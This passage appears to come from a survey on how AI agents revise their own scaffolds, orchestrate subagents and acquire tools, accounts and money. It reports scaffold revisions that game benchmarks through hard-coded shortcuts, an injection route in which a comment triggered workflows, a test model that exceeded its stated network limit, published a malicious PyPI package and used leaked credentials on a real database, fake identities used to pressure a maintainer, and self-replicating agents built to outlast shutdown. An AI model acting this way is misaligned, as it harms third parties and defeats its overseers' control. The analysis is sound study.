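The overall score is very close to the human one, but results vary a lot by area. About four fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from search, where the starting scaffold was nearly useless. On office work, which requires specific ways of processing documents, the gain was about 3 points, and Qwen3.7-Max made its scaffold slightly worse than the original. The lead over people on general tasks is two tasks out of 64. Models also tended to find their best changes early and then add harmful ones.

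Two features of the design probably inflate the models' results. Huang and colleagues kept only tasks on which better scaffolds tend to score better, so the gains would be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks. They found these tasks using scaffolds from earlier runs by four models, three of which (GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2) then took the top three places. The selection could have favoured the kind of scaffold these three write, though they may have ranked highest simply because they are strong models.

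In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues ran a similar contest with five models, four kinds of task and 111 scored runs. How much a scaffold improved depended more on which model revised it than on which coding scaffold that model worked in, and models did not consistently do better in their own vendor's scaffold. Skill at revising scaffolds therefore seems to depend largely on the model's weights, although gains varied a good deal with the task and the starting scaffold.

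### More attempts for the same budget

A revision cycle runs an agent on its tasks repeatedly, and repetition alone raises scores. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that earlier work on automatic revision never compared it with simply retrying each task on the same budget. They add that earlier studies revised the scaffold using test results from the same benchmark on which they reported its score.

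An invented example shows why both points matter. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 tasks, solves another 20 about half the time, and never solves the other 30. With one attempt at each task, it solves about 50 + 10 = 60. With five attempts at each task and tests that pick out any success, it solves more. The chance of failing a task with even odds five times in a row is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, so the model solves about 19 of those 20 tasks, and the total rises to about 69.

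A revision method that tries each task once under each of five successive scaffolds also makes five attempts per task. If it counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, it also reaches 69, even if all five scaffolds are equally good. With matched budgets, repeated attempts are also scored on five runs, so revision counts as useful only if it exceeds 69.

Suppose next that the revising model notices a file location that five of the impossible tasks share, and writes it into the scaffold. A single attempt now solves 65 of the 100 tasks, up from 60. On 100 new tasks of the same kind, with their files elsewhere, a single attempt still solves only 60. The 5-point gain doesn't carry over to new tasks, and evaluators can detect this only by testing the scaffold on held-out tasks.

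Wang and colleagues compared the methods on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method could use up to five runs per task and started from a scaffold with a single shell tool. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved across the three models. In the left column, the model had no test results and submitted one answer. In the right column, the model had test results, and a task counts as solved if any of the five runs solved it.

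| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the starting scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each drawing on the one before | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One scaffold, revised across all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A separate scaffold, revised for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Neither form of revision beat the best simple method in either column. Without tests, revising a shared scaffold did worse than leaving it alone, and GPT-5.4's score dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, a single attempt in the revised scaffold solved 69.7% on average, about 2 points more than in the original, so most of the apparent gain came from having five attempts.

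The comparison with repeated attempts may be unfair to revision if a better scaffold also helps with later tasks. A scaffold needs revising only once, while the attempts must be repeated for every new task, and picking the best one requires a test that a real user may not have. Wang and colleagues checked whether the improvement carries over by revising on 45 tasks, selecting a version on 10 and testing it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after revision. With 34 tasks, they could have missed a gain of a point or two, but probably not one as large as papers on the method report.

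The second stage of *HarnessDev* supports the same conclusion. Over ten rounds of revision, Qwen 3.7 Max gained 13.9 points on tasks whose results it could see and 1.4 on hidden ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 13.4 and 3.2 points, respectively. GPT-5.5's revised scaffold did 3.8 points better on hidden tasks when GPT-5.5 ran in it, but 10.3 points worse when Gemini did. Only Opus 4.8's revised scaffold improved on hidden tasks with both models, by 4.4 and 2.7 points.

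The objection doesn't undermine every positive result. *Evo-Bench* and Xu's study of GPT-5.6 Sol both scored their final scaffolds on held-out tasks. *Meta-Harness*, which describes one of the methods that Wang and colleagues criticise, reports that a single machine-written scaffold raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that weren't used in the search for it. The large gains in *Evo-Bench* and Xu's study came mainly from search tasks, where the starting scaffold couldn't handle the material. On Terminal-Bench, as Wang and colleagues point out, a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that a model can solve at all. Once a scaffold has the part it was missing, further revision seems to produce few improvements that carry over.

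### Scaffolds for a single game

Self-built scaffolds aren't always meant to carry over. Wang and colleagues got much better results by letting an agent adapt its scaffold to one game at a time. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games without instructions, in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with a human baseline. The agent started with VISTA, a human-built scaffold, with its memory functions switched off. During each game, the agent could rewrite its memory, instructions, tools and automatic triggers for that game alone, within a budget of 2,000 actions.

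Over the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it only refined its play and 77.5 when it could also revise the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. Both are relative gains of about 80% on the same budget. With memory alone, Opus scored 59.3 and Terra 25.9, so the tools and written instructions added a good deal. The tools the models wrote included one that compares successive frames and another that records how game states connect. On one game, Terra's score went from 11.8 to 100.

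On five longer strategy and simulation games from EdgeBench, with 12 hours for each, the gains were smaller, at 13.3% for Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit this kind of revision because they leave room for improvement, are unlike anything in training, and give detailed feedback as the agent plays. Fitting a tool to one game would be overfitting in a general scaffold, but it does no harm when the agent needs to play only that game and the feedback comes from the game, not from an answer key.

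### Where the gains come from

To split a gain into its sources, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, compare four scaffolds. S(H₀) is the score of the original on the tasks used for revision, and S(Ĥ) that of the revised one. H₀^scale is the original with as much computing per task as the revised scaffold uses, for example through several attempts and a majority vote. Ĥ^neutral is the revised scaffold after the removal of any shortcuts that fit only the benchmark. The gain ΔS = S(Ĥ) − S(H₀) then has three parts:

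T = S(H₀^scale) − S(H₀), the gain from extra computing

O = S(Ĥ) − S(Ĥ^neutral), the gain from overfitting

G = S(Ĥ^neutral) − S(H₀^scale), the remainder

The total gain, ΔS, is the sum of the gains from overfitting, extra computing and a remainder. In one case, a small Qwen model gained 51.4 points on a set of mathematics questions. Overfitting accounted for about 40 of them, and extra computing and the remainder for about 6 each. One recurring shortcut on this benchmark was a rule favouring an answer option that happened to be correct unusually often.

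Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and revision system, and 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting made up 54% of the gain and extra computing 14%, which leaves 32% as the remainder, G. An AI agent looks for shortcuts and a person reviews its proposals, but any shortcut they both miss is counted in G, so G is an upper limit on real improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the software benchmark where the remainders looked best, G was 100% of the gain for two models, yet both did worse on held-out tasks with the revised scaffold than with the original.

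The oddest result comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent moves and cleans objects by text commands. Claude Opus 4.8 revised the scaffold for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. The code grew from 66 lines to 503 and solved every task in the search set, but it never called the Qwen model. Opus had hard-coded the usual locations of 47 kinds of object and how to handle each kind of task. In the notation A = (θ, Σ), the agent no longer used θ, so its apparent improvement came from the program Opus had written.

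Most of these experiments used small models, with a stronger model revising the scaffold. In three of them, Opus 4.8 revised its own scaffold. Its score rose by 48.6 points on the mathematics questions, but all of that gain was overfitting. It rose by 6.9 points on a creativity test, with three quarters of the gain coming from extra compute, and did not improve on SWE-bench Verified.

### What a model still needs from others

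For command-line work, a current model needs very little from a scaffold. With one shell tool and a short prompt, GPT-5.4 solved about 75% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 at the first attempt, and none of the revisions to this setup that Wang and colleagues tried improved performance on new tasks. The model does need the shell, but a deployer provides that by granting access, with little engineering.

The ARC-AGI-3 results allow a rough comparison of what people and models each contribute. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 4.6 in Codex and 21.1 in a specialised scaffold that people had built for such games. Its own additions raised the score to 38.2, about as large a gain as the specialised scaffold had given. Opus 4.8 did no better in the specialised scaffold (43.3) than in Claude Code (44.3), but its own additions added 34 points. Two models on one benchmark can't establish a trend, but it would make sense for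 stronger models to depend less on scaffolds written for them.

Some of the dependence may come from the scaffolds a model was trained in. *Finding the Right Fit* describes Polar, a method for training a model inside existing scaffolds. The same model gained 0.6 points from training in Qwen Code, its own vendor's scaffold, and 22.6 from training in Codex. One explanation is that earlier training had already fitted the model to Qwen Code. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gets a similar benefit from developing Claude and Claude Code together, though their data can't confirm it. If so, an outsider's scaffold, or one that the model writes in an unfamiliar style, would start at a disadvantage unrelated to its design.

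Models depend more clearly on help while they write a scaffold. The builders in *HarnessDev* worked inside Claude Code or Codex, those in *Doc2Harness* inside OpenCode, and those in *Evo-Bench* inside a fixed loop modelled on Claude Code. Xu's model started from a 49-line seed, which suggests that a builder needs far less than these products, but it still received the grader's output after every round. Models seem to need reliable feedback more than a good starting scaffold. ELITE revised coding agents without task scores, but it had fixed checks on every new version, and GPT-5.4 lost more than 5 points when it had only its own judgement to rely on.

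A deployer who supplies only a crude scaffold can therefore expect higher costs and, on work such as web research, many more failures at first. If the agent can edit the scaffold and see which attempts succeed, the initial failure rate is a poor predictor of its later ability.

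## How a model starts and directs subagents

In Xu's study, GPT-5.6 Sol built an independent review into its scaffold. This review was nearly a subagent, since it ran in a fresh context. A full subagent also has its own agent loop, and the agent that started it can start others alongside it and combine their results. Orchestration means deciding how many subagents to start and what each should do. These decisions can come from a program the deployer wrote, a program the model writes for the task, or directly from the model's weights.

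### What starting a subagent involves

Suppose the programmer's agent has to run a test suite that prints thousands of lines. If it runs the tests itself, all of that output goes into its context window. In Claude Code, it can instead call a tool named Agent with a message that describes the job. Claude Code then starts a second agent loop for the subagent. The test output goes into the subagent's context, and the main agent gets back a few lines about what failed.

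Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists what a new subagent receives. It gets a system prompt, the message the main model wrote, and usually the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the repository's state. It doesn't get the conversation so far, or the files the main agent has already read. If the programmer mentioned in the chat that one folder is off limits, that reaches the subagent only if the main model put it in the message. (A variant called a fork copies the whole conversation.)

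The subagent has most of the main agent's tools, or fewer if its definition restricts them. Claude Code always removes a few from ordinary subagents, including the tool for asking the user a question, so a subagent with an ambiguous task has to guess or raise the problem in its report. Its permission requests still reach the user. The main agent might work at Feng and colleagues' level 3, where an agent consults its user, but its subagents can't.

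When the subagent finishes, only its report goes into the main agent's context, not the steps behind it. The subagent may have read web pages that nobody vetted, so Claude Code labels the report as subagent output that carries no authority from the user. The main agent can send a finished subagent a follow-up message, and the subagent continues with its full history.

Each kind of subagent is defined in a text file that gives its name, a description of when to use it, and optionally a prompt, a model and a list of tools. A person can write this file or ask Claude to write it, and a running session normally picks up the change within seconds. So the model may have written the definition of a subagent that it later starts.

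Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons for splitting long work between contexts. In a single long context, Claude sometimes stops early and reports the job as done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when checking them. It also loses details of the goal, such as a prohibition, as the scaffold repeatedly summarises the history. The two Anthropic engineers who wrote the paper are reporting observations of their company's own product, and they give no measurements.

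### Orchestration in the deployer's code

In the oldest arrangement, a program calls the model in an order a person has fixed. To rank sixty job applications, for example, the program starts one agent for each application, waits for all sixty to finish, and passes their results to another agent that merges them. Anthropic calls this a static workflow.

Here, orchestration does belong to the deployment. The model does the work inside each call, but a person decided how many calls to make and what each was for, and anyone can learn both by reading the program before it runs.

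The claim is weaker in a common variant. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes how developers can define subagents in their own program, which the main agent can then start. The developer sets the kinds of subagent, but the main model decides when to start one and what to tell it. The developer can also limit which kinds an agent may start. If a coordinating agent's tool list permits only a "worker" and a "researcher", for instance, a request for any other kind fails.

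Static workflows take work to build, and Anthropic notes that they tend to be generic because they have to handle every edge case. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes an employee who, in June 2025, was writing code to make the company's Kimi model collect stock-market information every day. Around the hundredth line of branching rules, she realised that she was building a multi-agent system by hand. If a model could already use tools and handle long tasks, it might be able to set up that system itself.

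### A script that the model writes

Anthropic released dynamic workflows for Claude Code in late May 2026. When the user asks for a workflow, Claude writes a JavaScript program for that one task. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes three main functions the program can call: `agent()` starts one subagent, `pipeline()` starts one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` starts several tasks together and waits for all of them to finish. Anthropic's runtime executes the program in the background, outside the conversation.

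A short script for finding time-zone bugs might look like this (the example is invented):

```javascript
export const meta = { name: 'time-zones', description: 'Find time-zone bugs' }

const shape = { type: 'object', required: ['paths'],
  properties: { paths: { type: 'array' } } }
const first = await agent('Which source files handle dates?', { schema: shape })

const reports = await pipeline(first.paths, path =>
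  agent(`Look for time-zone bugs in ${path}.`))

const usable = reports.filter(r => r !== null)
return await agent(`Try to refute each finding and list the survivors:
${usable.join('\n')}`)
```

The first call starts a subagent that searches the code. The `schema` option makes it return a list in a fixed format, so the script can use the result directly. If the list has 40 files, the `pipeline()` call starts 40 subagents, each with its own context and one file to examine, and at most 16 run at once. The last subagent gets all the reports and tries to refute them. Only its answer goes back to the main conversation, because the 40 reports are stored in the script's variables.

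With this script, Claude can't stop after file 35 and call the job done, because an ordinary loop goes through the list. But the choices Claude made when writing the script still shape the result. If a subagent fails permanently, `pipeline()` puts an empty value in its place, and the `filter` line removes that value. The final answer would then cover 39 files without mentioning the fortieth. Anthropic's sample script also drops empty results. A carefully written script would count them and report that files are missing.

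The script can't read files or run commands itself, so its subagents do that. It also can't use the clock or random numbers, so a relaunched run makes the same calls in the same order and can reuse saved results from agents that had finished. The user can't give input during a run except to answer permission requests, so a user who wants to approve one stage before the next begins has to run each stage as a separate workflow.

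Anthropic's documentation currently gives these limits for subagents and workflows:

| What the limit applies to | Default | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of subagents below the main conversation | 3 | Enforced; a setting changes it |
| Subagents running at once, outside workflows | 20 | Enforced, except when the ultracode setting is on |
| Subagents over a whole session, outside workflows | No limit | – |
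| Agents running at once in a workflow | 16, or fewer on a small machine | Enforced; a setting raises it to as many as 256 |
| Agents in one workflow run | 1,000 | Enforced |
| Size Claude should aim for in a workflow | Fewer than 10 agents (fewer than 5 on the cheapest paid plan) | Advice to the model |

The time-zone script starts 42 agents, far more than the suggested number, but the suggestion is only text that Claude Code sends to the model. Above 25 agents, the user sees a warning, but the run continues. Only the cap of 1,000 agents would stop it. An ordinary subagent can't launch its own workflow because Claude Code withholds the tool for doing so.

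OpenClaw, another agent scaffold, instead sets a limit per parent, allowing each agent five active children by default. The total allowed grows quickly with depth, since two layers allow 5 + 25 = 30 subagents and a third adds 125. Vendors also change their limits. According to *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a page by the add-on seller Claude Fast, Claude Code first let subagents start others in June 2026, with a cap of five layers. Anthropic seems to have tightened the cap since. A deployer who never changed these settings may have had several different limits within a few months.

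In a dynamic workflow, the deployment sets the limits on orchestration and the model makes the decisions within them. Anthropic wrote the functions and set the caps, and an administrator can switch workflows off for a whole organisation. Claude divides the work, writes every subagent's task, decides what to do with the results, and can choose which model each subagent runs on.

The user can still read the plan before it runs, which is an advantage over an agent that starts subagents one by one, but how often Claude Code prompts them to do so depends on the settings. In manual mode, a prompt before each run lists the planned phases and displays the script on request. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, the prompt appears only before the first workflow. If ultracode is also on, the prompt never appears, and Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task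 without being asked. Before version 2.1.210, the keyword that requests a workflow also worked inside a code-change comment that another program had passed into the conversation, so a request for dozens of agents didn't have to come from the user.

A user who likes a script can save it as a command and share it with everyone who copies the project. The saved script then works much like a static workflow, except that a model wrote it and possibly nobody has read it.

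### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

The largest documented use of dynamic workflows is a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, mainly because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it. He ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

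Sumner began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. A workflow then produced a table of how long each data field's memory has to stay valid, with two agents reviewing each proposal. Sumner read the guide and the table himself. Then, in a trial on three files, one agent translated each file, two reviewed the translation and another applied the corrections.

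The full run on 1,448 files went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the repository, and some ran Git commands that set aside or wiped out the others' unfinished work. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow so that its instructions banned anything slow and every Git command except committing a specific file. He then split the work into four workflows, each with its own copy of the repository and 16 agents. Today's default cap is also 16 agents, but it applies to each run separately, so four runs gave him 64 at once.

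At its peak this set-up produced about 1,300 lines per minute, and at first none of the code worked. Later workflows fixed the compiler errors, got the individual commands running and went through the test suite. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught one bug in code that had compiled cleanly. The code handed a block of memory to a library that would close it later, but freed it immediately, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again.

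Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that, 11 days after the first commit, the port had roughly 750,000 lines of Rust and passed 99.8% of the existing tests, and that it was not yet in production. According to Sumner, Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own installation, which contained Bun 1.4.0 when the newest public release was 1.3.14.

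Claude wrote the scripts and the code, but Sumner did much of what a project manager would do. He chose the target language and decided to translate everything literally and at once rather than gradually. For most of the 11 days he watched the workflows, read their output and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the loop that had produced it instead of fixing the code by hand. The ban on Git commands also came from him. Like the suggested workflow size, it was a prompt instruction that nothing enforced.

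The task also suited this method unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and Bun's tests, which contain about a million assertions, are written in TypeScript, so they didn't depend on the language of the rewrite. Few software projects can give a model feedback this reliable. One port by an expert who works for the vendor can't show how well the method works on other projects, or how much of the result a single agent would have achieved with more time.

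### Orchestration trained into the weights

In the third arrangement, the model works without a script, using a tool to start subagents turn by turn, reading what comes back and picking the next step. An ordinary Claude Code session works this way. Moonshot AI has published how it trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, to do this. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and training adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

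During training, an orchestrator has tools for creating subagents and giving them tasks. Only the orchestrator's weights change. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, small ones at first and larger ones later. The Kimi Team froze them because it is hard to tell from the final result which agents did well. An answer may be correct despite a subagent's mistake, or wrong even though some subagents succeeded. With frozen subagents, the training treats their reports like any other tool output, and credit or blame goes to the orchestrator's decisions.

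For a task x and a solution y, the reward is

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The last term, r_perf, measures how good the solution is. On its own it tended to produce what the report calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself, so training never tests whether delegation would have helped. To counter this, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. But the orchestrator can earn that reward by starting pointless subagents, so r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training. If they didn't, the model would be rewarded until the end of training for starting subagents on tasks where they don't help, since trivial subtasks are easy to complete.

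The training also limits how long an attempt may take, measured in critical steps:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

An attempt consists of stages, indexed by t. In each stage, the orchestrator takes S_main(t) steps, usually one, and subagent i takes S_sub,i(t) steps. The measure counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each stage. Suppose a task requires checking 12 sources at 10 steps each. A single agent's count is 120. If an orchestrator starts 12 subagents, one per source, and then combines their reports, the count is 1 + 10 + 1 = 12. If it gives six of the sources to one subagent and one each to six others, the count is 1 + 60 + 1 = 62, so an even split gives a lower count.

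Adding twelve more subagents that only repeated the work would double the total work but leave the number of critical steps at 12. Critical steps therefore measure delay, not total work. Moonshot AI's own product reflects this difference, as a task with many subagents uses several times the credit of a normal one.

The training tasks include no instruction to work in parallel. They involve so many independent sources or such long documents that a single agent can hardly finish within the step limit. As training went on, both accuracy and the number of agents working in parallel rose.

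Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, states that the model can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls without predefined roles or workflows. The technical report finds that on broad searches the system runs 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with a larger speedup when it has to reach a higher score. Accuracy also rose from 72.8% to 79.0%, measured by item-level F1, which combines the share of wanted items the system found with the share of its finds that were right. The speedup is far below 100-fold, presumably because every stage waits for its slowest subagent and many tasks have few independent parts.

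Kimi K2.6 followed in April 2026, with up to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls in a task. Moonshot AI again reports a 4.5-times speed-up in almost the same words as before, so the figure may be the old measurement. All of these numbers come from the developer, and they mostly measure speed rather than whether more agents let a model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't.

This arrangement is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that orchestration belongs to the deployment. A deployer who installs Kimi K2.5 also installs its trained tendency to divide work in certain ways, which can't be read or edited in a file. Users can read a dynamic workflow's plan before it runs, but Kimi K2.5's plan appears one call at a time, so they have to run the model to see how it will split a task.

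Deployers still control whether the tendency has any effect. The orchestrator can start subagents only through a tool in the scaffold, and the scaffold can limit its steps. In one of Moonshot AI's tests, the main agent had at most 15 steps and each subagent at most 100. In Claude Code, a rule that denies the Agent tool stops Claude from delegating to subagents through it. But an agent with a shell, network access and credentials for a model service could still write a small program that calls a model in a loop, much as GLM-5.3 wrote its own client for the bank's tools. Its ability to start subagents then depends more on what it can reach from the shell than on its list of tools.

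## How a model acquires tools, accounts and infrastructure

To call another model from its shell, an agent needs a connection to a model service and a valid key. Many other additions to an agent's set-up have similar requirements. Some need only what the deployer has already granted, while others depend on companies that have no relationship with the deployer.

### Six kinds of acquisition

The table orders these additions by how far they reach beyond the original deployment.

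| What the model acquires | What it needs from others | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A helper script used once | Permission to write and run code | The deployer |
| A tool saved for later sessions | Lasting storage, and a scaffold that loads the tool next time | The deployer, or whoever maintains the scaffold |
| A connection to an outside service | Network access and usually a key or password | The deployer and the service |
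| An account | An email address or phone number, and often proof that the applicant is a person | The service, and the email and phone companies |
| Rented computing power | An account and a way to pay | The cloud provider, the payment company and the owner of the money |
| A process that outlives the session | A machine that stays on, and something to restart the process if it stops | Whoever runs the machine or pays for it |

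The programmer's agent might write a helper script that strips the passing tests out of a long report. It can do this with the shell she connected, and her scaffold may never list the script as a tool, even if the script does something that a listed tool would have blocked. If the agent saves the script in the project folder with a note that later sessions should use it, she can reject it by deleting the file.

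From the third row on, outsiders also help decide what an agent gets, although the deployer can still block everything by keeping the network closed. The rows don't always come in this order. For example, an agent with permission to schedule jobs on the deployer's own computer can start a lasting process there without an account or any money. An agent can also take resources without permission. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran code on its servers. ITWeb points out that somebody else was paying for every machine the agents used.

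### When agent-written code becomes part of the agent

Once the agent has saved a script, it is unclear whether the script is a product of the agent's work or part of the agent. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) argues that in most agents something outside the agent settles this, such as the file system, the program that loads tools, or the operator. In DeepSeek Harness, for example, a package that the model defines during a run exists only in memory and disappears on restart, and keeping it requires a configuration change. A scaffold that loads every file in a given folder would keep the same code indefinitely.

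Dalek is Xie's attempt to bring this decision inside the agent. It is a program made of components that communicate by messages, and it reaches the language model through one of them. The machine keeps a description, G, which contains the full text of every component it is supposed to have, and a ledger, H, which is a history it can add to but never rewrite. After a restart, the machine rebuilds its components from H. It makes copies of itself from G, and each copy starts with an empty history. Xie therefore identifies an individual by the pair (G, H), so two machines with the same G are still different individuals.

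New code becomes part of the machine when a component called the constructor installs it and both records include it. Xie tried this with a small task, writing "hello" to a file called notes.txt and reading it back. The machine had no tool for handling files, so its model, deepseek-chat, wrote one. The first two versions failed their tests and the third passed. The constructor installed the 14-line tool under the name `file`, and the model used it to finish the task. The whole process took about 90 seconds.

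When the machine copied itself, the copy had a byte-for-byte identical tool but no notes.txt, and trying to read that file produced an error. On Xie's definition, only the tool had become part of the agent. A restart would also restore the tool, though Xie tested this on a different component. A component can be part of the machine without being useful. In an earlier attempt, the model hard-coded the task into a component that the constructor installed but nothing ever called. That component seems to meet the same formal conditions, but Xie concludes that the machine gained nothing.

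The answer on authorisation should worry a deployer more, because Dalek authorises its own parts. The model has to ask the constructor to install anything. In another experiment, Xie removed the component that makes copies, and a model rewrote it from a description of its job. The request to install it included the power to change the machine's components, start new machines and shut the machine down, and the constructor granted all three. The rule for granting such requests is in the constructor's code, which the machine can replace by the same route. A deployer who wants a veto would have to put it in the host system, but the host that Xie specifies supplies only execution, storage and networking, with no permission rules.

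The machine's description also leaves out the model's weights. It contains the prompt, the agent loop and the address of a remote model, so a copy inherits the scaffold and calls the same model service as its parent. The service's provider could cut off both.

Xie's definition works less well for the later rows of the table, because Dalek doesn't record what a component does directly to files or over the network. For example, a tool might open an account with an outside service. A copy would inherit the password only if the model had written it into a component's text. The service would still hold the account and could close it for both the parent and the copy.

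Xie ran each live-model experiment only once and supplied the goals, and the prompt for the first task named the `file` tool. Xie therefore claims only that this route exists and does not estimate how often it would work.

### Accounts and money

To put an application online, an agent needs an account with a hosting company, a way to pay, and an API token, which is a key that lets a program use the service. The hosting company Cloudflare (2026) notes that people used to arrange all three. Since 30 April 2026, an agent has been able to open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, buy a domain name and get the token itself.

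The agent opens the account on behalf of a developer, who supplies the identity and the money. The system relies on the payment company Stripe and, according to PPC Land (2026), works for developers who are already signed in there. A person still has to accept the terms of service, according to Neowin's *AI agents can now provision Cloudflare on behalf of their users*. Doolpa's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Open Accounts, Buy Domains* (2026) reports a default spending cap of $100 a month per provider. With a sponsor like this, an agent can get a new account and computing power almost as easily as it can connect to a service for which it already has a key.

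*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes how developers are giving agents money through existing payment networks and through wallets on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The method affects who can cut off the money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that make payments, distinguishes three arrangements. If the agent has permission to charge a user's card, the user can withdraw that permission. If a company holds the money for the agent, the company can freeze the account. If the money is in a blockchain wallet, whoever has the secret key controls it. Nobody can switch off such a wallet, although a seller can decline its money.

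Money alone doesn't get a model past an identity check. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents identities that are independent of any human operator. If services accepted these, an identity check might no longer lead to a person who is accountable for the agent. But many services still expect customers to have a phone number and pass a test designed to keep out bots.

### The account that Claude Mythos 5 registered

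One model got past these checks without a sponsor. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The test also ran without the misuse safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and needed an account to do it.

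The PyPI account required an email address, and getting an email address required a phone number. The model couldn't find a free phone number, so it tried to get money to pay for one. Every attempt failed. According to Anthropic's later assessment, these attempts involved online payment processors and cryptocurrency. Eventually the model found a free email service that PyPI accepted, registered the account and published the package.

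The later assessment numbers the model's actions, 1,881 in all, which shows where the time went:

| Actions | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 | The model reaches the real internet |
| 60–69 | It decides to publish a package |
| 85–300 | It tries many email providers |
| 300–560 | It looks for a phone number and briefly for money |
| 1,395–1,450 | It publishes the package, and outside systems install it |

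The model took more than 1,300 actions between the decision and publication. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that about 150 of the transcript's 1,022 pages concern tests meant to keep out bots. Identity checks caused a long delay, but the model could keep trying other providers until one accepted it. Such checks also held back the models in RepliBench, a set of replication tests from the UK's AI Security Institute.

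The package ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic now thinks that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model had now acquired an email address, an account, a place to distribute software and access to another firm's data, all without spending any money. PyPI's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

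Anthropic's July account attributed the model's conduct to its belief that the internet it had reached was part of the simulation. The later assessment makes this claim less firmly, because the model had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real. Either way, the deployer's own refusal was only a sentence in the prompt. If the network had been closed, the model could not have applied to any of these providers.

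Some acquisitions depend on one person's judgement. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes a separate test in which the same model created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The attempt failed.

### Agents that pay for themselves

Mythos 5 never obtained any money, though a small sum might have bought it the phone number. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, without continuing human involvement. Such an agent must earn revenue, hold the funds, buy computing power and replicate, so that no single company can easily shut it down. It must also adapt its methods when conditions change.

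Qu and colleagues arrange these abilities in stages. An ordinary agent stops when its sponsor revokes its credentials. An agent that covers its own costs still stops if its host shuts down the machine. If it has copies on several hosts, it can survive as long as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies start and λ_takedown the rate at which hosts or authorities remove them. An agent with 10 copies that started 2 a day and lost 3 a day would be gone in ten days.

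The condition for paying its own way is

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is the expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The agent doesn't need to be good at every kind of work, since one profitable niche would be enough.

The evidence that agents can earn this much is thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a cost of roughly a dollar an hour, or $168 a week, for running an agent on a MiniMax model. That would leave about $32 a week for all other costs, but the two figures come from different systems, and the source for the income is a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, agents completed about 2.5% of the work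 to an acceptable standard. Newer models may do better, but the benchmark doesn't measure profit.

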